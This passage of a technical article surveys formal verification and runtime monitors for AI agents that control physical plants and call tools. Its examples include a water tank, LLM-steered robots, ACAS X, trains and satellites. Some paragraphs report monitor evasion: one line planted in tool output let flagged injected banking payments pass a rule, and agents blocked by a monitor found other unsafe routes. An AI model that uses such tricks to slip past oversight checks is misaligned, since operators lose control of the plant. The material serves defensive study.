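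The model's strategy is to release just enough animals to reach the equilibrium. For example, if a = b = 3 and d = g = 1, the equilibrium is 1 for both populations (in thousands, say), and the required minimum might be 0.5. If there are 0.8 prey and 0.6 predators, the department releases 0.2 prey and 0.4 predators. Both rates of change are then zero, so the populations stay at 1 however long it is until the next opportunity to release animals.

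The invariant is that each population is at least its minimum and at most its equilibrium value. The upper limit is needed because the department can only add animals, so it can't bring a population down to equilibrium. Once both populations are at equilibrium, they stay there for any interval, so the invariant holds again for the next round. The model's 49-line tactic proves this for all permitted values of the constants and any number of rounds.

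The competition benchmark with the same equations covers only 3.64 time units, about one cycle of the two populations. The task there is instead to count how many times the populations cross a certain circle around the equilibrium. Four enclosure tools did this in 1.6 to 81 seconds. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that the quantity e^(−x−3y)·x·y³ never changes, which keeps the populations on one closed curve forever, but it couldn't count the crossings. An engineer may therefore need an invariant to show that a plant stays safe and an enclosure to find out how it behaves within the safe region.

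The strategy also depends on exact numbers. If the department releases slightly too many prey, their number exceeds the equilibrium value and the invariant fails, because the department can't remove animals. The populations might still stay above their minimums, but proving that would need a different invariant.

### Why the model doesn't have to be trustworthy

A language model can write a convincing proof that is wrong. Suppose x starts at 0 and rises at rate 1, so x² is 1 after one second. A model might conclude that x² stays at 0 because the rate of change of x² is 2x, which is zero when x is zero. This reasoning is circular because x is zero only while x² is 0, which is the claim to be proved.

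KeYmaera X's ordinary rule for flows doesn't allow this assumption. The predator and prey proof needed a less common rule that allows it but also checks further rates of change where necessary. For x², the rate of change of 2x is 2, so the check fails and the prover rejects the false proof. KeYmaera X applies all such rules in a small core program called the kernel. A tactic can only request proof steps, so a bad proposal wastes time and money but can't turn a false formula into a theorem.

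Bugs outside the kernel have the same limited effect. The model's tactic for the predators and prey contains several otherwise pointless steps that work around a bug in KeYmaera X. In the 2026 competition, another bug made the prover discard a completed proof about a car because the proved statement no longer matched the original word for word. Both bugs wasted effort, but neither produced a false result. However, the kernel and the separate program that KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic must both be correct.

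Qian and Platzer applied the same principle to enclosures. The tools that compute them contain a lot of fast numerical code, which is hard to verify. So they had three tools record the steps of their calculations, and wrote a separate program to check the records. It accepted all eight records from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two tools, including JuliaReach's for the enzyme model. A rejection means that the recorded steps don't prove the enclosure is correct, though it may still be. The rejections led Qian and Platzer to programming errors, which they used to produce wrong enclosures on other problems. Checking the accepted records took between 16 seconds and half an hour.

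No checker can verify that the formula describes the right plant or goal. In the tank formula, someone might add the limit x ≤ 100 to the conditions inside the braces, perhaps because the tank is only 100 cm high. The flow in the model would then stop at 100 cm, and the prover would confirm that the tank never overflows even if the agent could fill it at any level. Kabra and colleagues found a milder problem when they removed the planning step from their synthesis program. It still produced three verified results, but one wasn't the solution the user had asked for.

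## Checking each command before it reaches the plant

A proof about the tank's interface protects a real tank only if a program, called a runtime monitor, applies the interface's rule to every tool call. The monitor sits between the agent and the plant, checks each call against the verified rule, and then passes the call on, changes it or replaces it.

### A trusted fallback

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running plant. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a switching rule. The advanced controller, here the AI agent, runs the plant as long as the switching rule accepts its commands. When the rule rejects one, the fallback takes over.

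The rule has to look beyond the command itself. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, would keep the plant safe forever. The rule accepts a command if it meets two conditions:

1. The plant stays safe until the next decision, whatever it does within the limits of the model.
2. At the next decision, the plant is in a recoverable state.

Under this rule, a plant that starts in a recoverable state stays safe forever. Every accepted command leads to another recoverable state, and if the rule rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle.

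In the quick tank, readings come every four seconds and commands take effect one second later. The fallback can be the old rule with a threshold of 60 cm. The recoverable states are then the same as the winning set found earlier by abstraction: a closed valve with a reading of 24 to 100 cm, or an open valve with a reading of 20 to 97 cm. This gives the following switching rule:

| The agent wants to | Accept at readings of (cm) |
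|---|---|
| Leave an open valve open | 20–85 |
| Open a closed valve | 24–90 |
| Leave a closed valve closed | 40–100 |
| Close an open valve | 35–97 |

Suppose the valve is open at a reading of 87 cm and the agent proposes to leave it open. The next reading will be at most 99 cm, so a monitor that checked only the next reading would accept the proposal. But closing the valve takes another second, and by then the level could be 102 cm. The Simplex rule therefore rejects the proposal and closes the valve at once. If the valve is instead closed at 87 cm, the agent may open it, because the level falls for one more second before the water starts to flow.

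### Monitors from proofs and barrier functions

Someone who turns a verified rule into code by hand can make a mistake. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, avoids this by deriving the monitor from the verified formula through a series of proof steps. In the tank formula from the previous section, the agent sets the rate v to +3 or −4 cm/s. The monitor for its choices is

(v = 3 and x ≤ 85) or (v = −4 and x ≥ 40).

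If a choice satisfies this condition, the safety proof covers it. ModelPlex can also check the plant by comparing successive measurements with the flow in the formula. After four seconds of filling from 60 cm, the formula predicts exactly 72 cm. A reading of 75 cm would mean that the water is rising faster than the proof assumed, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the fallback may still prevent an overflow. A reading of 66 cm would fail the test too, even though it is harmless, which is a good reason to put a range of rates in the model.

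A barrier-function filter limits how fast the plant may approach danger. For the upper limit of the tank, the margin is h = 100 − x, and the filter requires

h′ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may therefore shrink only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 0.2 per second, filling at 3 cm/s is permitted up to 85 cm. The same condition for the lower limit permits draining at 4 cm/s down to 40 cm, so the filter arrives at the same rule as ModelPlex. If the agent controlled an adjustable pump instead of a valve, the filter could pass on the permitted rate closest to the one the agent asked for. At 90 cm, for example, it would reduce 3 cm/s to 2 cm/s.

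The theory assumes that the filter acts continuously. With α = 0.5, the filter would permit filling at 94 cm, and a fill command held for five seconds would raise the level to 109 cm. To prevent this, α times the longest holding time must be at most 1. The filter must also permit at least one command in every safe state. The tank meets this requirement because the filter permits filling below 40 cm and draining above 85 cm.

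All three methods require that the fallback can still keep the plant safe after every accepted command. In a barrier-function filter, the fallback is whichever command the filter still permits.

### Checking a language model's robot commands

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind for robots steered by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model receives the robot's position, its distance measurements and the distance to the goal, and proposes speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. When an obstacle is near, the monitor computes a set that encloses every position the robot could reach under this plan. If the set touches an obstacle, the monitor adjusts the commands to move the set away. If this doesn't produce a safe plan within one time step, the robot follows its previous safe plan,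 which ends in a stop. Otherwise it carries out the first command of the new plan, and the cycle starts again.

The monitor predicts the robot's motion from recorded data rather than from known equations of motion. Hafez and colleagues recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space. The monitor fits a linear model to these data and then enlarges the prediction to allow for noise, for the model's largest errors on the recorded steps, and for situations that lie between the recorded ones. The last allowance depends on how sharply the robot's behaviour can change from one situation to another. The researchers estimated this from the same data and assumed that they had recorded enough for the estimate to hold. That assumption is the weakest part of the guarantee, because no finite recording can rule out a sharper change in an unrecorded situation.

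The proof also assumes that the noise has a known limit, that the obstacles don't move, that the robot detects all of them instantly, and that it can always stop within a fixed number of steps. The proof covers the robot's position only at each time step, not in between.

The simulated TurtleBot3 had no collisions in the published tests, and a small real car also avoided its obstacles. Each check took from 0.04 seconds, with three obstacles and three steps, to 0.22 seconds, with five obstacles and ten steps. The language model could answer at most 1.5 times a second, so the check was a small part of the delay in most of these tests. Looking further ahead made the monitor both safer and less restrictive. It let the robot come within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, while a simpler monitor that looked only one step ahead needed a margin of 0.5 metres and still failed to prevent some collisions.

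*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) checks a whole plan before the machine moves. A language model translates the user's requirements into logic, and an expert reviews the translation. One program then checks conditions on the states, such as "the arm is empty before it picks up a block", and another checks conditions on the order of events. If the plan fails, the language model receives a report of which step broke which rule and writes a new plan, up to a fixed number of attempts. In one test, the model's plan put block 5 on block 3, which already had block 2 on top. The model corrected the plan after one such report.

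Xu and colleagues criticize monitors that approve a plan one step at a time, because approved steps can lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached. The Simplex rule guards against the equivalent problem for safety, which is reaching a state from which the plant can't be kept safe. However, SafePilot assumes finitely many states and one outcome for each action. These assumptions suit blocks on a table, but not a tank whose level can rise by anywhere from 4 to 12 cm between readings.

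### Monitors that act only when the agent makes a call

Most monitors for language-model agents come from office software, where little changes until the agent acts. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translate a company's policies into logical constraints with the help of a language model and a person. A solver then checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any that violate a constraint. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, this reduced violations without lowering overall accuracy.

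*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which uses a solver to check a tool call against rules while the model is still writing it. A typical rule is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model rewrite it. On τ-bench, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

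*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract, with a precondition for calling the tool and a postcondition that a valid result must meet. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 90% of a set of financial analysis tasks, compared with 85% for the best alternative. These completion rates don't measure how many accidents the contracts prevented.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) use temporal logic to write rules about the order, number and content of tool calls. They use the same rules to score finished runs and to block calls during a run. The milder of two blocking modes blocks the call and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent repeats it exactly. This mode improved the compliance scores of five of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. The stricter mode ends the run after three violations of the same rule, and three of the models scored lower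 with it than with no monitor.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, October 2026) tested such rules on two public collections of recorded attacks. The attacks in STAC combine calls that each look harmless on their own, while those in AgentDojo hide instructions in text the agent reads. The rules required prior approval for five kinds of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or changing a device's settings. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless AgentDojo runs.

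The false alarms occurred mainly because the recorded AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, whether or not it was part of an attack. On the banking tasks, a more specific rule that flagged only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared in earlier account data reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70%.

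The researchers made 94% of the flagged banking runs pass that rule by planting one line of text that looked like an account entry. The trick stopped working entirely once the monitor accepted only results from lookups the agent had actually made. For the same reason, a tank's monitor should read the gauge directly rather than rely on the level in the agent's log.

### When the unsafe act is a missing call

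The rule "never open the valve above 90 cm" uses the exact upper limit that the Simplex table gives for a closed valve in the quick tank. If the agent opens the valve at a reading of 50 cm and makes no further call, the tank overflows between 18 and 55 seconds after the reading, even though the only call in the agent's log obeys the rule.

A monitor that runs only when the agent makes a call can't prevent this. Agent-C can look up the current state of a tool, which could include the water level, but only when the model proposes a call. In AgentLTL, an engineer could add the rule that every call to open the valve must eventually be followed by a call to close it. But a run can't break this rule until it ends, because the closing call could still come. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules only after the run has ended, when the water has already spilled.

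A deadline makes the rule enforceable. If the valve opened after a reading of 50 cm, it has to close again within 17 seconds. If it opened after a reading of 90 cm, it has only four. The monitor then needs two things that most monitors for office software lack:

- A clock that keeps running when no calls arrive. Otherwise the deadline passes and nothing happens.
- A default action, in this case closing the valve. Otherwise the monitor can only record the overflow.

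The tank's interface already has both. A timer is still useful as a second line of defence in case the gauge stops reporting.

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that involve time, but they had to write the logs themselves because none of the public collections records when calls took place. In a building example, a compressor may start only if a damper opened within the past three hours, and the monitor correctly flagged a start four hours after the damper opened. However, the monitor checks these rules only when an action occurs. To catch a missing action, the log would also need a regular tick, so that the monitor could apply a rule such as "at no tick has the valve been open for more than 17 seconds".

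### Calls that time out and are repeated

When the reply to a tool call gets lost, the valve may still have opened, and an agent that assumes the call failed will send it again. Repeating "open the valve" is harmless because the valve is already open, but repeating "let water in for ten seconds" can add water twice. If the level starts at 60 cm, one call raises it to at most 90 cm, but two can raise it to 120 cm.

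*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper designed to keep agents from duplicating an action when they retry a tool call. Before repeating a call, the wrapper checks whether the first one already took effect. It also gives each call an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving software recognize and ignore copies. In a simulation with artificial failures, the wrapper greatly reduced duplicate actions, and agents completed about as many tasks as without it.

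Checking for an effect is harder when the effect is gradual. If the gauge can be wrong by 2.5 cm in either direction, two readings can differ by 5 cm even when the level hasn't changed. Water rising at 1 cm/s takes more than five seconds to show a clear difference, so an agent that checks after three seconds could wrongly conclude that the valve is still closed. A sensor on the valve itself would show sooner whether it had opened.

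If a result fails its postcondition, ToolGate discards it and leaves its record of the world unchanged. This works well for a failed web search, but a valve may have moved even though the reply was invalid. The monitor should instead treat the valve's position as unknown until it has measured it.

An idempotency key doesn't protect against a command that arrives late. Suppose the agent calls for the valve to open at 50 cm, gets no reply and tries again successfully. It later closes the valve at 88 cm. If the first call arrives after that and the valve's software has no record of its key, the valve opens again. Each call therefore needs an expiry time, and the monitor has to check the call against the state of the plant when it arrives, not when it was sent.

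### What to do when the agent loses permission

An operator may withdraw an agent's permission to act, for example because the agent has behaved strangely. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks, and he advises engineers to define approved exit states in advance. Industrial standards, and the positions that valves take when they lose power, may already specify some of these states, but engineers have to check that they cover every case. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a loss of permission from a fault, since an agent can lose the authority to continue even when the machine is working perfectly and the action is safe.

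In the tank example, a monitor that stops the agent has to hand the valve to a controller that keeps running, such as the rule with the 60 cm threshold, because neither valve position is safe for long. If the monitor freezes the valve open, the tank overflows. If it closes the valve and switches itself off, the level can fall from 60 to 20 cm in ten seconds. The controller needs its own permission to operate the valve, and that permission must stay in force when the agent's ends.

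Hafez and colleagues assume that obstacles stand still, so stopping is safe for their robots. A robot that stops in front of a moving vehicle may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The drifting spacecraft from the previous section can't stop at all, so its approach has to be safe at every moment when someone might call it off.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends a test that applies the same idea to any machine, in which engineers withdraw permission at random points and compare the result to the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the equipment. In the tank, this delay has the same effect as latency. If the agent's last call to open the valve can still take effect three seconds after the operator decides to withdraw permission, the monitor has to allow for up to 9 cm of extra water.

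Returning control to the agent also needs a rule. If the agent gets control back as soon as its proposals are acceptable, and then drives the plant straight back toward the limit, control may switch back and forth many times a minute, which can make the plant unstable. Making the agent wait before it gets control back solves the problem. Unlike a lock on the valve, the wait can't cause an overflow, because the fallback keeps operating the valve.

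### What caution costs

A monitor that has to allow for more errors leaves the agent less freedom. For each monitor, the table shows the range of tank levels in which the agent can make any call or none. The third column lists what else the monitor allows for.

| Time between readings (s) | Delay of the monitor's command (s) | Other allowances | Agent's free range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | none | 24.4–96.7 |
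| 4 | 1 | none | 40–85 |
| 4 | up to 3 | none | 48–79 |
| 4 | up to 3 | gauge error of 2.5 cm | 50.5–76.5 |
| 4 | up to 3 | one lost command | 64–67 |
| 4 | up to 3 | both | none |

The last monitor leaves the agent no freedom. The delay in the table is the monitor's, so a simple program that reads the gauge every second and acts within a tenth of a second leaves the agent 72 of the tank's 80 cm, even if the agent needs half a minute for each decision, as the heater agent did. Speeding up the fallback can therefore give the agent more freedom than speeding up the agent itself.

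Blocking unsafe calls doesn't by itself make an agent useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short periods. In one study on τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the evidence comes from a single study.

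On the same benchmark, however, Agent-C's agents completed more tasks within the rules than agents without a monitor. One likely reason is that Agent-C helps the model find a permitted call instead of only rejecting the forbidden one. A plant leaves limited time for this, because the water keeps rising while the model rewrites its call. If no acceptable call arrives before the deadline, the monitor has to use its default action, even if the agent's next attempt would have been better.

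## What verified aircraft, trains and satellites show

The tank has one quantity and two commands. Researchers have also verified parts of real control systems for aircraft, trains and satellites. These systems differ in how many commands the controller can give, how complicated the motion is, and whether a safe fallback exists. Comparing them shows which of these features make verification possible.

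### Advice that keeps two aircraft apart

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, as a successor to a system from the 1970s. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 vertical-speed advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

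An advisory is a discrete command, like a tool call, but a pilot carries it out, so the latency is the pilot's reaction time. The designers assume that the pilot responds within five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, they assume three seconds and a third of gravity.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores that its designers computed in advance. The table divides the possible encounters into about 29 million regions, too many to include in a hybrid automaton. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore first proved, without using the table, in which positions and at which speeds each advisory is safe. They then compared the table's advice with these safe positions and speeds.

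Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). A pilot who responds at once but does only the minimum reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, the aircraft's total climb after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet, so it has climbed 100 feet after about 5.55 seconds. The intruder must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so it must have started more than 500 + 800 × 5.55, or about 4,940, feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the required starting distance grows by 4,000 feet.

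A pilot who climbs faster than the advisory requires ends up even further above the intruder, so if the slowest permitted climb is safe, every faster climb is too. In general, an intruder is in the safe region of a climb advisory if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet to the side of the slowest permitted path or more than 100 feet below it.

Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision can happen if every advisory meets this condition when ACAS X issues it. They proved similar results for delayed responses. The condition covers every future moment, which makes it awkward to test billions of times, so they also expressed it as inequalities in the current distance, height and speeds, and proved the two versions equivalent. An earlier attempt to prove safety directly from the inequalities had been much harder, and most of the work went into simplifying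 arithmetic with 18 variables. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) treats the change between versions as a refactoring, a rewriting that preserves the properties that matter, and transfers the safety theorem with little extra effort.

### Comparing the proof with the real table

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. Because the proof already covers everything that can happen after an advisory, each check is a short calculation. A cluster of ten computers with 48 processor cores each finished the checks in about eight days.

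Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) reported in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that, with a three-second delay, the table's advice was either safe or had no safe alternative in 97.7% of the stored states. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion states that they called counterexamples, the advice failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it.

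The 97.7% figure includes states in which no advisory passes, so it isn't the share of states in which the advice was safe. A better estimate comes from the 2016 paper, whose check covered the 196 billion states in which ACAS X had given no earlier advice. With the same delay, and vertical acceleration of up to a third of gravity before the pilot responds, the check found 15 billion counterexamples and another 11.6 billion states with no passing advisory. The advice therefore met the condition in about 86% of the states checked. This figure doesn't show how often real flights are at risk, because the designers spaced the stored states more closely where encounters are more dangerous.

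In one counterexample, following the table's advice nearly causes a collision. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and descends at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude while still about 1,800 feet apart, and the intruder later passes about 1,000 feet below. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and 22 seconds after the advisory the intruder passes 67 feet below. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve. The ACAS X team had independently found a similar case through simulation.

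Many other counterexamples are less serious because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later. It often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot unnecessarily. Jeannin and colleagues therefore verified a second set of regions, called safeable, in which the pilot can follow the current advisory for a few seconds and a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. This is similar to the Simplex rule, which accepts a command if the fallback can still take over afterwards.

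With this more lenient test, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one remaining counterexample, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet above the pilot's own aircraft. The intruder is descending at 3,000 feet per minute and the pilot's aircraft at 2,000. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The fastest descent it can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to get out of the way, and by then it is too late to climb. An immediate advisory to climb, or not to descend, would have kept the aircraft apart.

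Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. It checks only the stored states, but in flight ACAS X interpolates between them, so an advisory can score best in the middle of a cell without scoring best at any corner. The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and it leaves out ACAS X's adjustments for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft. The researchers discussed one remedy with the developers, which was to add a runtime monitor for the final advisory.

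*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight and models the encounter as a game in which the pilot has to choose an acceleration before knowing what the intruder will do. Its conditions guarantee that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier theorem's, under which every response that complied with the advice was safe. The intruder's acceleration also needs a limit, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

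### How far ahead a train has to brake

A train can stop, which makes its safety easier to prove. At the most advanced level of the European Train Control System, a radio centre gives each train a movement authority, a stretch of track that it must not leave. Platzer and Quesel proved in *European Train Control System* that trains can't collide if each stays within its authority and no two authorities overlap. This reduces the safety proof for any number of trains to one about a single train and the end of its authority.

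Platzer, in *Train Control Verification*, describes a simple controller with two commands. If the distance to the end is more than a threshold SB, the train accelerates at a rate A; if it is less, the train brakes at a rate b. The controller decides at least once every ε seconds. Between decisions, the position changes at the current speed v, and the speed changes at the commanded rate. The smallest safe value of SB follows in three steps:

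1. A train that brakes at once needs v²/(2b) to stop. As Platzer, in *ETCS Verification*, writes it, a train at position p can stop before the end e only if v² ≤ 2b(e − p).
2. The controller may decide to accelerate just before the train reaches the threshold. Until the next decision, the train travels up to vε + Aε²/2, and its speed rises to v + Aε.
3. From there it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop.

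The threshold must therefore satisfy

SB ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

The table shows the distance a train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) needs for different intervals between decisions. The train can brake at 1 m/s² and accelerate at 0.5 m/s².

| Time between decisions (s) | Distance before braking (m) | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Smallest safe SB (m) |
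|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 81 | 41 | 840.5 | 921.5 |
| 10 | 425 | 45 | 1,012.5 | 1,437.5 |
| 30 | 1,425 | 55 | 1,512.5 | 2,937.5 |

If an engineer allowed only the braking distance of 800 metres and the controller decided every two seconds, the train could overshoot by about 121 metres. An agent that took 30 seconds per decision, slightly less than the heater agent's average, would need almost three kilometres of clear track. Having a fast program decide when to brake would reduce this to about 920 metres, and the slow agent could still do everything else.

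Platzer and Quesel found that a controller modelled on the official specification alone was unsafe, because the specification didn't state the constraints that safety requires. One problem was that the radio centre in that model could move the end of the train's authority to any point, even one too close for the train to stop. A safe model has to restrict both the train and the radio centre.

Their proofs use symbols for the speed, the braking rate and the other parameters, so one theorem covers many trains. They also proved that the system is unsafe without the constraints. KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, completed the proofs almost automatically. Further proofs covered disturbances such as wind and friction, and a common type of speed controller.

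### Freight trains with air brakes

The first European model omits several forces that matter for a long freight train. *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, by Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, includes the slope and curvature of the track, resistance that grows with speed, and air brakes whose force builds gradually as the pressure change travels along the train. Every earlier proof had left out at least two of these effects.

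A verified controller can be unsafe if its model leaves out track slope or the time brakes take to reach full force. A 1% downhill slope reduces the braking rate of the train in the table by about 0.1 m/s², which lengthens its braking distance from 800 metres to nearly 890. On level track, if the brakes take ten seconds to build up steadily to full force, the distance grows to about 996 metres. In both cases, a controller that started braking 800 metres before its stopping point would overshoot.

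The researchers had to prove safety without knowing which track the train would use. They represented slope and curvature by unspecified functions with known upper and lower limits, so that a railway can later insert its own map. Even without air brakes, calculating the exact stopping distance requires trigonometric functions, and no algorithm can decide every statement about such functions. The researchers therefore had the controller use polynomials that they proved are never smaller than the true stopping distance.

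An estimate of stopping distance that is much too large would be safe but wasteful, because trains would stop long before the end of their authority. Kabra and colleagues began with a cautious estimate, then refined it to account for slope and curvature, air brakes and resistance, with a new safety proof each time. The controller allows any acceleration within the train's physical limits until braking becomes necessary, so it can also monitor an unverified driver program.

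*Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) reports that no train overshot in any simulated scenario. The proof already covers safety within the model, so the simulations add little evidence for it, but they measure how much track the controller wastes. Such proofs may also be getting easier to produce. The language-model pipeline described earlier, from Kabra and colleagues, handled a train with air brakes and speed-dependent resistance, including a nested loop for the different stages of braking.

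### Verifying a satellite agent's decisions

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe the closest older counterpart to a tool-calling agent in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They developed control software for satellites that fly in formation and tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. In low Earth orbit, such satellites would have to operate on their own for most of each 90-minute orbit, because a ground station can reach them for only 5 to 15 minutes as they pass overhead.

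The control software has four parts. A conventional feedback controller steers the satellite, and another program calculates paths. A third part translates measurements into short statements, such as "thruster x is broken". The fourth part, the agent, receives only these statements and responds with requests, for example to calculate a path to a position in the formation, to follow that path, or to switch a thruster to its second fuel line. The agent is a readable program, unlike a language model, and consists of beliefs, goals and rules for choosing what to do next.

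Dennis and colleagues give several reasons for not putting such an agent into a hybrid automaton:

- A chain of logical reasoning turns into many modes with identical physical behaviour.
- A verifier may have to examine each mode several times, once for each range of values with which the system can enter it.
- These ranges depend on everything that happened before, so it is difficult to check one part of the system separately or to reuse results after a change.
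- The automaton is only a model of the agent, whereas certification may require a check of the program that actually runs.

They therefore verified only the agent's decisions. They proved that the agent never chooses something it believes to be bad, not that nothing bad ever happens. A model checker ran the agent's real code and, after each action, tried every combination of statements from a chosen list that the agent might receive next, including those that meant the action had failed.

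In one test, a satellite had to take the middle position in a line. The researchers assumed that every request for a path eventually produced one, and that following the path led to the right place. Under these assumptions, the checker confirmed that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. The check took ten seconds and covered 33 states. Without the first assumption, the researchers could still prove that the agent either comes to believe this or never receives a path.

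The checks also revealed two cases that the agent's rules didn't cover. A thruster could break after the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster could fail again. The researchers added rules for both. Earlier tests had missed these cases, although the researchers had used a "gremlin" program to simulate hardware faults and had pushed physical test satellites off course by hand.

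The proof doesn't show that the satellite is really in position, which would require separate proofs that the paths are correct, that the controller follows them and that the sensors are accurate. Dennis and colleagues prefer to state such assumptions openly instead of hiding them in a model of the world. They also simplified the problem by assuming that the agent reasons instantly, and they had the checker vary only some of the possible statements because the number of combinations grows too fast. The same separation helps with several agents. In an example with two rescue robots, they checked each robot individually and combined the results under the explicit assumption that messages arrive.

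They also criticize the approach used for the tank, which lets the agent make any permitted call. Such a model may raise false alarms by including accidents that the real agent would have avoided. This is a good argument when someone can check the agent's rules, but nobody can do that for a language model, so an engineer who dismisses such an accident as a false alarm is relying on untested judgment.

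### A neural network in the loop

A neural network is harder to verify than the satellite agent because it has no readable rules. It can be easier to verify than a language model, because a program can calculate limits on its output if the network is small enough. The network also has to be checked in a closed loop with the plant it controls, because each output affects the next input.

Safe regions simplify this task. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* sorts aircraft encounters into four groups by how much depends on the current choice. The last column shows the same groups for the quick tank with its valve open, using the limits from the Simplex rule.

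| Group | Meaning for the aircraft | Tank level at a reading (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable | After any choice now, the intruder is still avoidable at the next step | 35–85 |
| Critical | The intruder is still avoidable at the next step only after the right choice now | 20–35 and 85–97 |
| Unsafe | No choice now guarantees this | 97–100 |
| Fail | A collision is unavoidable or has already happened | Below 20 or above 100 |

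The network's choice matters only in critical states. Suppose a tiny network, invented for this example, closes an open valve whenever

max(0, x − 80) − 0.9 · max(0, x − 84)

is positive. Between 20 and 35 cm the result is zero, so the valve correctly stays open. Between 85 and 97 cm the result has to be positive. A program can look for the lowest possible value by bounding each part separately. The first part is at least 5 and the second at most 11.7, which gives a lower bound of −6.7 and proves nothing. But if the program divides the range into four pieces of 3 cm, the lower bounds are 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. The network therefore makes the right choice at every level in the range, including all those between any test points.

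With a similar check for the closed valve, the tank stays safe indefinitely if it starts in a safeable or critical state. The proof doesn't need an enclosure that follows the tank through thousands of decisions. However, the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input's range must be split into four pieces, a network with one input requires four checks and a network with seven requires 16,384. This makes subdivision infeasible for a language model that reads thousands of words.

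### What made verification possible

| Case | Commands | Motion in the model | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 16 advisories | Straight horizontal flight with bounded vertical acceleration | A later advisory, if there is time |
| Trains | Drive freely or brake | One dimension, with slopes, curves and air brakes in the US model | Brake to a halt |
| Satellite agent | Requests for paths, movements and fuel lines | None | Outside the proof |
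| Network on the tank | Open or close the valve | One level with bounded rates | A simple threshold rule |

A proof could cover many possible commands with a few inequalities. A train may choose any of infinitely many accelerations as long as it has enough track left, and one inequality covers all of them. ACAS X has 16 advisories and a huge table, but the same few inequalities apply to every entry. The number of cases became a problem when the proof had to cover the agent's reasoning. With 20 true-or-false statements, the satellite's model checker would have to handle about a million combinations after every action.

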